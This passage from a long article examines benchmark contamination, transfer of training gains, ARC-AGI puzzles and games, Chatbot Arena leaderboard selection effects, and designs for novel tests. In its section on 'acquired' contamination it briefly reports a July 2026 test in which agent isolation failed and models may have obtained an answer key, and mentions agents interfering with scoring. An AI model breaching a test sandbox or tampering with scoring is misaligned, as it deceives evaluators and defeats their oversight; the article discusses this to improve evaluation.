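However, the control for MuSR, another set of mysteries called TrueDetective, was too hard to be very informative. Olmo 3 scored 28% on it, when guessing would give about 24%. A model that can barely do a task might improve at detective reasoning without its score changing. The control for ZebraLogic was ARC Challenge, which tests school science rather than logic puzzles, so it is also unsurprising that the score stayed flat. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

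By contrast, the only control well suited to detecting transfer to a related benchmark showed some. HumanEval, like MBPP, consists of tasks that require writing short Python functions, and Olmo 3 could already solve more than half of them. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised its HumanEval score by 11.7 points, compared with 7.2 points on the unpractised half of MBPP. Both gains have a margin of error of about 10 points, so chance could explain why the HumanEval gain was larger.

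Olmo 3's post-training data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set, so many of the supposedly unseen puzzles weren't new to the model. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

The researchers also trained the model on texts from Olmo 3's data that were close to the test items but weren't duplicates. This barely helped on MuSR or MBPP, and they conclude that a similar topic isn't enough. But for MuSR, the closest texts weren't very close, and a manual check found nothing resembling a MuSR problem among them. A better comparison would be to train on new murder mysteries built from different clue trees. I expect these would help about as much as the duplicates did, because both halves of MuSR improved equally. If so, the MuSR result would be an example of training on the test task.

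The researchers then tested a lower rate of duplicates. About 40% of the training texts closest to an MBPP problem (the nearest 0.1%) were duplicates, or roughly 4 per 10,000 training examples. To match this rate for MuSR, they mixed four semantic duplicates of each practised story into a set of 10,000 ordinary post-training examples. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 and two Qwen models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unpractised stories than the same models trained without the duplicates.

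Spiesberger and colleagues call this dose realistic. That holds for basic Python exercises but not for MuSR, which had no duplicates in the data they searched. With 125 practised stories, murder mysteries made up 5% of the training examples. For Olmo 3, part of the difference also arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

### Facts that a model can't work out

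In the MuSR experiment, better reasoning and exposure to the benchmark could both raise the score. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) removed the first possibility by using invented facts that reasoning could not recover. Each task describes a small program or database query with one missing value, and gives a meaningless key and four possible values. A private list matches each key to its correct value. An excellent programmer who hasn't seen the list can only guess, and will be right 25% of the time.

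Singh created 2,048 such tasks, half in Python and half in SQLite, a database system. For each model and language, he trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to an unchanged model. Adapter A learned the facts for one half of the tasks and adapter B learned those for the other half. Every task therefore had one adapter that had seen its fact and one that hadn't:

effect of exposure = average over tasks of (accuracy with the exposed adapter − accuracy with the other adapter)

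Both scores come from the same task, and both adapters had the same amount of training in the same format, so neither difficulty nor familiarity with the format can explain the effect.

| Model and language | Not exposed | Exposed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQLite | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 points |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 points |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQLite | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 points |
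| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 points |

If a model either recalls a fact or guesses, an effect of 3.22 points means it recalled about 4% of the facts, and 10.66 points means about 14%. These rates are low, given that each fact appeared in 64 training examples. But Singh ran the adapters at well below full strength, so the size of the effect partly reflects his settings. It isn't an estimate of how much ordinary web leaks raise scores.

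The effect was still 3.21 to 10.31 points when Singh paraphrased the tasks, and 2.80 to 5.60 points when he renamed the tables, columns or data fields. The keys and their values stayed the same, so a rewording test would miss much of this leakage.

The scores without exposure stayed at chance, even though those adapters had practised hundreds of tasks in the same format, because there was no general rule to learn. MuSR did have one, and scores on the unpractised half improved by about 20 points. When a benchmark is contaminated, leaked facts help only with the questions that need them, while practice with a method can also help with new questions. Most benchmark items involve both facts and a method, so the two effects are hard to separate on an ordinary test.

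### Dose, later training and answer length

The effect of a leak also depends on how often the test appears in the training data and what the model learns afterwards. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. The test set has 5,000 competition problems, which require written solutions rather than multiple-choice answers.

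Models trained on ten or fewer copies of the test set scored about as badly as those that had seen none. With around 100 copies, scores jumped to nearly the maximum. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies make up a large share of the training text, roughly 2% for the largest model (344 million parameters) and about 20% for the smallest.

The loss on the reference solutions was much more sensitive to leaked copies than the scores were. A single copy lowered the loss below the level that Schaeffer and colleagues estimated a clean model could reach with unlimited computation. That estimate is shaky because they extrapolated it from five small models, but a leak can clearly change a model's predictions long before it changes the number of correct answers.

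When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to almost zero at every dose. The models had memorised solutions without learning to solve the problems. These models were too small to solve competition mathematics in any case, so the result is weak evidence about larger models, which might learn a method from the same solutions.

Later training could weaken a model's memory of the test solutions or make its effects hard to recognise. Adding fresh text reduced the effect of the leaked problems, as Bordt and colleagues had found with multiple-choice questions. Further training on MATH's official practice problems lowered the loss on the test problems for models that had seen fewer than ten copies of them, but raised it for models that had seen more. These heavily contaminated models were forgetting the test solutions, but their loss on problems with changed numbers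 usually fell. A developer who looked only at the original test could mistake the higher loss for a decline in mathematical ability.

Long memorised answers are harder to reproduce when a model samples its tokens at random, because each token adds a small chance of error. In the largest model, after training on 316 copies, switching from the most probable token to random sampling cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by almost 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. A model that can solve the problem has more room for error, because it can reach the same answer by a different route. A multiple-choice question may need only one memorised letter, so results from multiple-choice benchmarks probably overstate how easily a leak produces long correct solutions.

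### What carries over to a different task

Experiments with agents have measured transfer more directly. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used reinforcement learning to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model in one of five simulated settings, then tested it in all five:

| Training setting | Gain there | Average gain in the other four |
|---|---|---|
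| WebShop (online shopping) | 57.9 points | 4.8 points |
| SearchQA (questions with search results) | 14.9 points | 5.9 points |
| TextCraft (a crafting game) | 47.3 points | 6.7 points |
| AlfWorld (household tasks) | 65.4 points | 3.1 points |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | 21.8 points | −3.2 points |

On average, the model gained 41 points where it had practised and 3 points elsewhere, so about 8% of the improvement carried over. Transfer was much better within one setting. Practising only the easy WebShop tasks raised accuracy on the hard ones by 60 points.

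The results behind the averages also vary widely between pairs of settings. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18 points, while training on BabyAI lowered it by 18. Each setting has its own commands and ways of describing what the agent can see, so some of the losses may come from using the wrong commands rather than from worse planning.

*Gym-V* (2026) found a similar pattern with visual puzzles in six categories. Training on logic puzzles raised scores on unseen cognition puzzles by 11.0 points, but training on cognition puzzles raised logic scores by only 5.8. Geometry practice carried over less well, perhaps because many geometry puzzles had a shortcut that didn't work in other categories. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 models that were good at mathematics and found that only some had also improved in other areas.

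Skill may carry over better when models practise a wider range of tasks. *CrossEnv* (2026) trained agents on artificial tasks that each involved several software environments, then tested them on combinations they had never practised. Models of all three sizes improved. The two larger ones also got better at tasks requiring 16 to 28 actions, although no training task had needed more than 14. On outside benchmarks, models improved even on the tasks least similar to their training data, and greater similarity didn't consistently bring larger gains. This suggests that practice helped with more than near-copies of the training tasks. But some of the improvement could come from learning to call tools correctly, which is useful in almost any such test.

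### Inflated scores or general ability?

This evidence could mean that practice inflates benchmark scores by preparing the model for the test without improving the wider ability the test is supposed to measure. It could also mean that general ability consists of practice on enough tasks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the situation to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The analogy works for a contest with known conditions, but the tasks a general-purpose model will face aren't known in advance.

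Both readings can be right for different users. If practice raises a model's score on one type of prompt by Δ points, the gain across all of a user's prompts is

average gain = Δ × [w + (1 − w) × t]

How much a user benefits from a model's practice on a benchmark depends on the share of their prompts that are of the practised type and the fraction of the gain that carries over to the rest. Suppose practice adds 30 points to a benchmark score and 8% of the gain carries over, as in the experiment by Xi and colleagues. If 30% of a user's prompts are of the practised type, that user gains about 11 points. If only 2% are, the user gains about 3 points, so the benchmark overstates the improvement tenfold.

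A developer can increase the average gain by improving transfer or by practising more types of prompt, which raises w. If the practised types cover 95% of what people ask, poor transfer hardly affects the average. Spiesberger and colleagues raise this as a fundamental objection to their own work, since developers can perhaps bring all common tasks into the training data and make models useful even if their generalisation is mostly shallow. They reply that covering many tasks may still not be equivalent to handling new ones, and that anyone who accepts the objection should say openly that the usual separation between training and test data no longer holds.

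They also remark that "true hold-out has never been tried". By "true hold-out" they mean a strict separation of training and test data that covers semantic duplicates and has been verified in published training data. The remark seems fair for large models and ordinary benchmarks. Even Olmo 3's developers, who filtered and published their data, left in duplicates of every MBPP problem. Singh's invented facts do meet the requirement of strict separation, but they test only recall.

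A developer could test the two readings by varying how many types of task a model practises. They could take 40 types, choose 20 at random to leave out of post-training, and train copies of one model on 1, 5 or all 20 of the others. Every copy should get the same total number of examples, so that only the variety differs. If broad practice builds general ability, scores on the 20 omitted types should rise as the number of practised types increases. If practice only prepares a model for particular tests, those scores should stay roughly flat while scores on the practised types rise.

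The omitted tasks would have to be ones on which the model already does better than guessing but is far from perfect, and TrueDetective did not meet this condition. They should also come in several formats, since otherwise a model could improve just by learning how to present its answers. The developer would also need to search the practice data for semantic duplicates of the omitted tasks, using a better method than looking for shared runs of words.

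*CrossEnv* and the experiments by Xi and colleagues each cover part of this design. Xi and colleagues report that training in several settings gives better overall results than training in one, but results from a model trained in all five settings don't show how it would do in a sixth. Even the full experiment would start from a base model trained on much of the web, so the omitted tasks would be new only relative to its post-training.

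## Can there be tasks that neither the model nor its developer has prepared for?

If a developer leaves 20 types of task out of post-training, those tasks are new to the model, but the developer still knows what they are. It could choose training methods that happen to suit them, much as a teacher who has seen an exam can prepare a class without revealing any questions. A stricter test would use tasks that were new to the developer too.

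François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, distinguishes these two standards:

- System-centric generalisation is a system's ability to handle situations that the system itself has not encountered. The generalisation gap measures this.
- Developer-aware generalisation is its ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered.

Suppose a developer builds a spam filter by reading 1,000 emails and writing 50 rules by hand, instead of training a model. The finished program has never processed an email, so even those 1,000 emails are new to it by the first standard. By the second standard, only emails that the developer hadn't read would be a fair test.

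Chollet worries that developers can solve a test themselves and build the solution into the program. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in human intelligence tests, but Chollet credits its developer, Thomas Evans, with solving them. A wider range of tasks doesn't remove the problem if developers know the tasks in advance, as they did with GLUE, because they can prepare for each one.

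No task is new in every respect, so Chollet also describes degrees of generalisation. Local generalisation covers new examples of a known task, such as new emails for a spam filter. Broad generalisation covers unforeseen situations within a wide field, such as driving. Extreme generalisation covers new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. A language model has trained on far more text than its developers could read, so it can be harder to find a task that is new to the model than one that is new to its developers.

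### New puzzles in a familiar format

In 2019, Chollet published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, that were meant to be impossible to prepare for. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with blue. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the rules rely only on ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting, and inside and outside. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, uses the same format, but its puzzles are harder and take people about 300 seconds on average instead of 30. Official scores on both come from private puzzles.

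The private puzzles were new, but developers could still train models on the same format. A developer can ask a model to invent and solve similar puzzles, check the answers automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, and one of them might closely resemble a private puzzle.

In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) believe that leading models have overfitted the ARC format in this broader sense, whether or not their developers intended it. ARC's files store colours as digits. When the researchers tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, their prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the model's reasoning correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, though not that it had seen the private puzzles, because the public ones use the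 same colours. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much training on ARC material raised scores.

Teams in the annual ARC Prize contest openly prepare for its format. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best score on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. In that entry, several agents write and test programs for each puzzle, and another agent inspects and revises their answers. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices. These scores are evidence of system-centric generalisation, but they can't show how the same systems would do on a type of puzzle their designers had never seen.

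### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, which came out in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with short games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, describes several measures against preparation:

- Only 25 of the 135 games are public. The 110 private games are harder and have mostly different mechanics.
- The designers checked whether a single program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions put together. If so, they considered the games too similar.
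- The official ranking is for general-purpose models without special preparation, and all the models receive the same short prompt.

The score also depends on how quickly a player learns. If a strong human tester needs h actions to complete a level and the model needs a, then

level score = [min(1.15, h/a)]²

A model that takes 20 actions on a level where the person took 10 scores 25%, one that takes 100 scores 1%, and one that doesn't finish the level scores zero.

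Scores on the public ARC-AGI-3 games are poor evidence of general ability. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a purpose-built agent that scored 100% on them, and ARC Prize also published a program that gets 100% by replaying human solutions. It calls this task-specific overfitting. It uses "domain-specific overfitting" for systems that prepare for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for example by practising on thousands of imitations.

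To see how far such preparation carries over, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses with only three of the public games in mind. One harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a game outside those three, but left it at 0% on another game outside them. This example shows that performance with a harness sometimes carried over to games it wasn't built for, although the foundation concludes that it doesn't carry over to unseen games.

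At launch, the best general-purpose model scored 0.5% on the private games used for the official ranking. Eight months later, several had scores close to 100%. ARC Prize's *Results* includes the following:

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 83.9% | 72.44% |
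| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 95.8% | 100.00% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.2 points apart on the grid puzzles but 70 points apart on the games. Success on new puzzles of a familiar type was therefore a poor guide to success on an unfamiliar type, although different harnesses may account for some of the gap.

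The choice of harness can greatly affect scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider adapter. At low reasoning effort, its scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. About five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the low scores at launch may therefore reflect lost reasoning rather than an inability to handle new games.

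The rest of the improvement could come from greater general ability or from practice with similar games. Memorising solutions to the public games would help little with private ones that have different mechanics. GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, so it wasn't trying everything. But developers had known the format for months, and the foundation can more easily exclude a specially built harness than check a company's training data. The scores can't show whether any developer trained on imitation games.

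One further test would be to use the provider adapter to run a model trained before any of the games became public. This would show how well a model can do when it keeps its reasoning but has had no chance to practise. Another would be to give GPT-6 Astra unfamiliar games in a completely different format, to see whether its skill depends on the current format.

### Five routes to the answer

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, classify contamination by what information reaches the model and when. Take a private question that asks which gene causes a patient's rare disease, written from a published case report:

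| Type | How information about the answer could reach the model | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The question and answer are in the training data, perhaps reworded | Keeping the question private |
| Derivative | The case report is in the training data | Checking sources, or writing questions that combine several |
| Temporal | The question asks for a prediction from old evidence, but the training data include the later discovery | Asking about something still unknown at the training cutoff |
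| Distributional | Many similar questions have taught the model a shortcut | Changing or regenerating the questions |
| Acquired | The model finds the answer during the test | Isolating the test and reviewing a record of the run |

Angulo and colleagues claim that a private test set blocks only the direct route, in which a model trains on the test questions themselves. The training data can still contain the case report, the later discovery or thousands of similar questions. ARC-AGI-2 illustrates the distributional route, in which a model trains on similar questions, because developers could practise its format without seeing a private puzzle.

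The claim is slightly too strong for the acquired route. Keeping a benchmark private removes one source of answers for an agent with web access, although the agent could still find the case report. Privacy also weakens with use, because testing a model through a company's online service gives the company the questions. The ARC Prize Foundation therefore uses one private set for testing commercial models and keeps another for its contest.

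Having the source material in the training data isn't always a problem. Learning from case reports is a legitimate way to acquire medical knowledge, if that is what the question is meant to test. But if the question is meant to test reasoning from symptoms to an unknown cause, a model that remembers the report can answer without doing that reasoning. Angulo and colleagues accept this and define contamination relative to the ability a score is supposed to measure.

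Unlike the other four types, acquired contamination depends on the particular run. An agent may come across the answer in the files it has to work with or on a public website. The benchmark's creators don't control what each agent can reach when other people run the test, so whoever publishes the score has to check. Isolating the agent reduces the risk, but isolation failed in one widely reported test in July 2026, and accounts disagree about whether the models obtained an answer key by breaching it. Angulo and colleagues treat the incident as proof that isolation can fail, but not as evidence of how often it does. They also distinguish finding an answer from interfering with the scoring, which calls for a different remedy.

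The classification is useful as a checklist, but outsiders had trouble applying it consistently. Two coders independently recorded how well 29 reports and papers dealt with each type. For acquired contamination, they gave the same code 55% of the time, but their agreement corrected for chance was only 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Many of their disagreements were about whether the type applied at all. For derivative contamination, they agreed 79% of the time, but the corrected figure was zero because almost none of the documents addressed it, so the coders were likely to agree by chance. None of the 38 documents in the wider sample addressed all five types.

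### Other ways to make a test new

Each of the main designs excludes some forms of recall:

| Design | What it excludes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Private questions | Copies of the questions, as long as they stay private | Source material, known outcomes and practice with the format |
| Questions written after the training cutoff | Copies of the questions, and facts that were new after the cutoff | Older sources, familiar formats and searches during the test |
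| Generated tasks | Recall of particular answers, if there are enough versions | A memorised method for that type of task |
| Forecasts of future events | Recall of the outcome | Historical patterns and other people's forecasts |
| Open problems | Recall of a complete solution | Partial results and standard methods |

LiveBench, a benchmark that White and colleagues introduced in 2024, regularly gets new questions, many based on recent competitions, papers and news. The share of questions that are new to a model depends on when its training data end. If the evaluator replaces a sixth of the questions each month and a model's training data ended two months ago, a third of the questions are new to it. Evaluators also have to trust the developer's stated cutoff, which they usually can't verify. Even a newly written question may have an answer that predates the cutoff, or follow a pattern the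 model has been trained on many times.

Private and constantly updated tests also have practical drawbacks. In *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out that keeping questions private makes it harder for outsiders to verify results, and that changing the questions makes it harder to compare models over time, because a later set may be easier.

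One proposed solution is to publish the internal numbers that a reference model computes from each question, in a form that other models can use to answer the question but can't easily train on. This would require translating the numbers accurately between models with different internal structures. A model that can answer a question from those numbers might also be able to write the question out. Even if the method worked, it would only prevent training on the test questions themselves, and a developer could still train a model on similar tasks.

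Generated tasks have a different weakness, which is that training on some versions of a task can prepare a model for the rest. Suppose a template for a school mathematics problem can use any of 20 names and two numbers from 1 to 100, which gives 200,000 versions. If a developer trains a model on 10,000 random versions, a new random version has only about a 5% chance of being among them, so memorizing exact problems won't help much. But the model can still learn the method from those 10,000 problems, because it is the same for every version.

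Angulo and colleagues list regenerating test questions with a published generator among the remedies for distributional contamination. But a published generator also gives developers an unlimited supply of practice questions. *ARC-GEN* (2025) describes a program that generates tasks imitating ARC's, and a developer could use such a program for training as easily as an evaluator could use it for testing. To make the solution method new as well as the questions, the generator would have to produce tasks that require methods the developer hadn't anticipated.

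### Do private benchmarks last longer?

If leaked questions were the main reason for high scores, private benchmarks should remain useful for longer than public ones. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, looked for such a difference among 60 language-model benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the best models and their scores are near the highest level it allows. Their index is

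saturation = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of that difference

The index is close to 1 when the five best models have nearly the same score. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, which the researchers class as high or very high saturation. They found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks and concluded that hiding the test data doesn't by itself prevent saturation.

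This is weak evidence about private tests in general, because only four of the benchmarks were private. With so few, the study could easily have missed a large difference. If two of the four were saturated, for example, a 95% confidence interval for the share of all similar private benchmarks that are saturated would run from about 7% to 93%.

The classification also depends on the formula. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, the researchers treated a benchmark with n questions as if it had only √n. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 87% on 400 questions. Their method gives an index of 0.92, which counts as very high, whereas using all 400 questions gives 0.17, which counts as low. The researchers found that this choice had little effect on the order of the benchmarks, but it moved 82% of them to a different one of the five bands.

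Several explanations other than leakage could account for saturation:

- Developers may have spent years improving their models against the same format. Saturation was more common among benchmarks over five years old than among those under two years old (54.5% against 42.9%), but the trend with age was not statistically significant.
- The test may be too small to separate good models. Larger test sets went with lower saturation, although the standard error in the formula makes this partly automatic.
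- The best models may simply have mastered the task.

ARC-AGI shows how quickly a benchmark can saturate. Akhtar and colleagues cite it as an expert-written benchmark that had resisted saturation. By November 2026, the five highest ARC-AGI-2 scores in ARC Prize's results were between 93.8% and 95.8%. Their formula gives a saturation index of about 0.96 for these scores on the 120 puzzles in the private set for commercial models. The private puzzles no longer separated the best models, but we can't tell from that alone whether the models had practised the format, become better at reasoning, or both.

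### Questions nobody can answer yet

An evaluator can rule out recall of the answer more convincingly by asking about an event that hasn't happened yet. The evaluator has to record the forecasts before the event, because a model tested later may have learned the result. Angulo and colleagues warn that this often compromises tests in which models "predict" past events. Even when the event is still in the future, a model can use legitimate knowledge of how often similar events occur. A model with web access can also copy other people's forecasts, and so may score well without much forecasting ability of its own.

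Evaluators often score forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If every event in a contest has a true probability of 70%, a forecaster who says 70% averages 0.21 and one who says 60% averages 0.22. The difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so it would take about 320 independent questions to shrink the 95% margin of error to 0.01. Questions about the same election or war aren't independent, which makes the uncertainty larger. Winning a short contest is therefore better evidence that a model can forecast well than that it is the best forecaster.

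Open problems in mathematics also have no known answer to memorise, and other people can check a proposed proof. In 2026, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open since the 1970s. The conjecture is that if a network of points joined by lines stays connected whichever single line is removed, it has a collection of closed loops in which every line appears exactly twice.

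Nobody had proved this before, so the model can't have been repeating a stored proof. Its training data probably included partial results and standard techniques, but human mathematicians learn those too. A solution to a famous open problem is strong evidence that a model can combine what it has learned into something new. It is also evidence that contamination doesn't explain all of a model's benchmark success.

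### Why novelty doesn't measure everyday reliability

A published proof shows that a model succeeded at least once, but not how many other problems or attempts failed. Reliability is how often the model succeeds on the prompts people send. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. With 500 independent attempts and a dependable way to check them, it has more than a 99% chance of finding a solution. A user who asks once has a 1% chance, and most everyday answers have no automatic check to pick out the good ones.

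GPT-5.6 Sol solved a decades-old mathematical problem, yet its low score on simple puzzle games surprised OpenAI. The company then found that two settings for retaining reasoning and condensing long conversations had a large effect on the score. The same model can therefore do well or badly at a task depending on its settings, which a success in mathematics wouldn't have revealed.

Tests of novelty also select tasks that are unusual in having clear goals or checkable answers. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed rules and definite aims, unlike much of the real world. An open problem is useful as a test partly because experts can agree on whether a proof is correct, but someone who asks for advice on a difficult email may not be able to describe a correct answer.

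Everyday prompts are often not new, and users benefit when a model has practised similar ones. Suppose 2% of a user's prompts require something really new, and a new version of the model raises accuracy on those from 10% to 90%, which adds 1.6 points to overall accuracy. If the same version's error rate on the other, familiar prompts rises from 3% to 6%, overall accuracy falls by 2.9 points. The new version is then less reliable for that user, even though it handles novel tasks better.

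## Can scores on some prompts predict performance on prompts nobody has tried?

Most everyday prompts are of familiar types, but no evaluator has tested the exact wording and details that each user will type. To estimate how well a model will do on these prompts, evaluators can sample real users' prompts, rate what each prompt requires, or rely on the fact that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others.

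### Letting the public choose the prompts

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that opened in 2023, gets its prompts from visitors to its website. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The Arena turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from head-to-head results:

P(model i beats model j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

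Here πᵢ is a positive number that represents the strength of model i, and the model's published score rises with the logarithm of πᵢ. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them.

Visitors to the Arena can type anything, so there is no fixed list of questions to leak. But their prompts represent the site's visitors rather than all users. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the site limits prompts to 12,000 characters and that its visitors lean towards software developers. One sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mentioned Chaucer. The mix also changes over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Visitors also don't know which models will answer, so they can't choose prompts to suit a model's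 apparent abilities, as ordinary users do.

Visitors also vote for the answer they prefer, which may not be the more accurate one. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions, rather than how well models do long tasks with serious consequences.

### Overfitting an open leaderboard

Singh and colleagues combined records of two million Arena contests and found that some developers had tested many private versions of a model and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025. Even if all the versions are equally good, the highest score will probably overstate how good that version is, just as it would if a developer reused a test set to choose between models.

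The size of this effect is disputed. Singh and colleagues say in one passage that testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points in a simulation, but in another they give about 50 points for 20 versions. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the leaderboard's operator, LMArena, objects that these figures depend on a spread of scores that the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain disappears as new votes arrive.

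A rough calculation supports the operators on this point. After 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest score among 50 equally good versions will on average be about 14 points (2.25 standard errors) too high, and a 14-point lead means winning only 52% of the votes.

However, a developer's versions usually aren't equally good. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice and got scores of 1,052 and 1,069, a difference that chance can easily explain. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models ranked between them. The 38-point difference is slightly larger than its 95% margin of error of about 34 points. If it is real, a developer that published only the better version would keep the advantage no matter how many new votes came in.

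LMArena considers this good because it helps developers find their best models. That is true for people whose prompts and tastes resemble those of Arena voters, but the same models may not suit anyone else. The blogger Simon Willison complained that the Arena's first response ignored the incentive to submit dozens of models and publish only the highest score. LMArena later said it would mark a model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once. The new votes would correct for luck, but not for selecting models to suit Arena voters.

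Developers can also train on Arena prompts, and many prompts recur. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that the Arena had sent to Cohere, the AI company where most of them worked. In an average month, about 20% of the prompts were exact or close copies of others, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. The researchers estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models had together received less than a third.

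To find out how much such data could help, they trained three versions of a seven-billion-parameter model, replacing some of the usual training examples with Arena conversations. They tested the versions on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Share of training examples from the Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
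| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are highly specific to the Arena. LMArena replies that ArenaHard, unlike the Arena, has fixed prompts and no human voters. The experiment shows that training on Arena conversations can help with other prompts from the same source, but because of these differences it doesn't show how many places a model would gain on the leaderboard.

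Whether this is overfitting depends on how the model does with open-ended prompts from other sources, which the experiment didn't test. MMLU is a poor substitute, because training on conversations might make a model better at answering all kinds of requests without improving its score on multiple-choice exams. A better control would use the same judge to score the model's responses to prompts from another product's users.

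Both sides have an interest in the result. Cohere submits its own models to the Arena, as the researchers disclose, and LMArena runs the leaderboard.

### Conversation logs and paid work

A company can avoid some of these problems by randomly sampling prompts from its own logs. If it wants to know how often the model satisfies its users, it should keep repeated prompts in the sample, because users do send them. If it wants to check for overfitting, it should score repeated and new prompts separately. Suppose a tenth of the prompts are repeats, and the model answers 90% of those and 70% of the others correctly. Its overall accuracy is 72%, only 2 points higher than on new prompts. At the rates Singh and colleagues found, exact repeats are therefore unlikely to inflate a score much. Training on prompts in a similar style could matter more, and removing duplicates wouldn't correct for it.

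Logged prompts don't come with correct answers, so someone has to judge the replies. Logged prompts also leave out requests people stopped making because the model used to handle them badly. A sample of paid work partly avoids both problems, since a professional has already done each job and a client thought it was worth paying for.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of this kind, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. Both models had scored close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, so those scores were a poor guide to their performance on the freelance projects.

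Freelance projects are still a particular kind of work. A client has to describe the job well enough for a stranger to do it, which many people don't do when they type a prompt. Scores on the index are also weak evidence of how a model will handle quick questions, or work that depends on months of experience inside one organisation.

### Rating what a prompt demands

Another approach is to describe each question by the abilities it requires, so that results on some questions can support predictions about others. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote 18 rubrics for this purpose. Each has levels from 0 (the question doesn't require this at all) to 5 or more:

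- Eleven rubrics are for skills, such as logical reasoning, understanding text and working out what other people believe.
- Five are for knowledge, such as natural science or everyday life.
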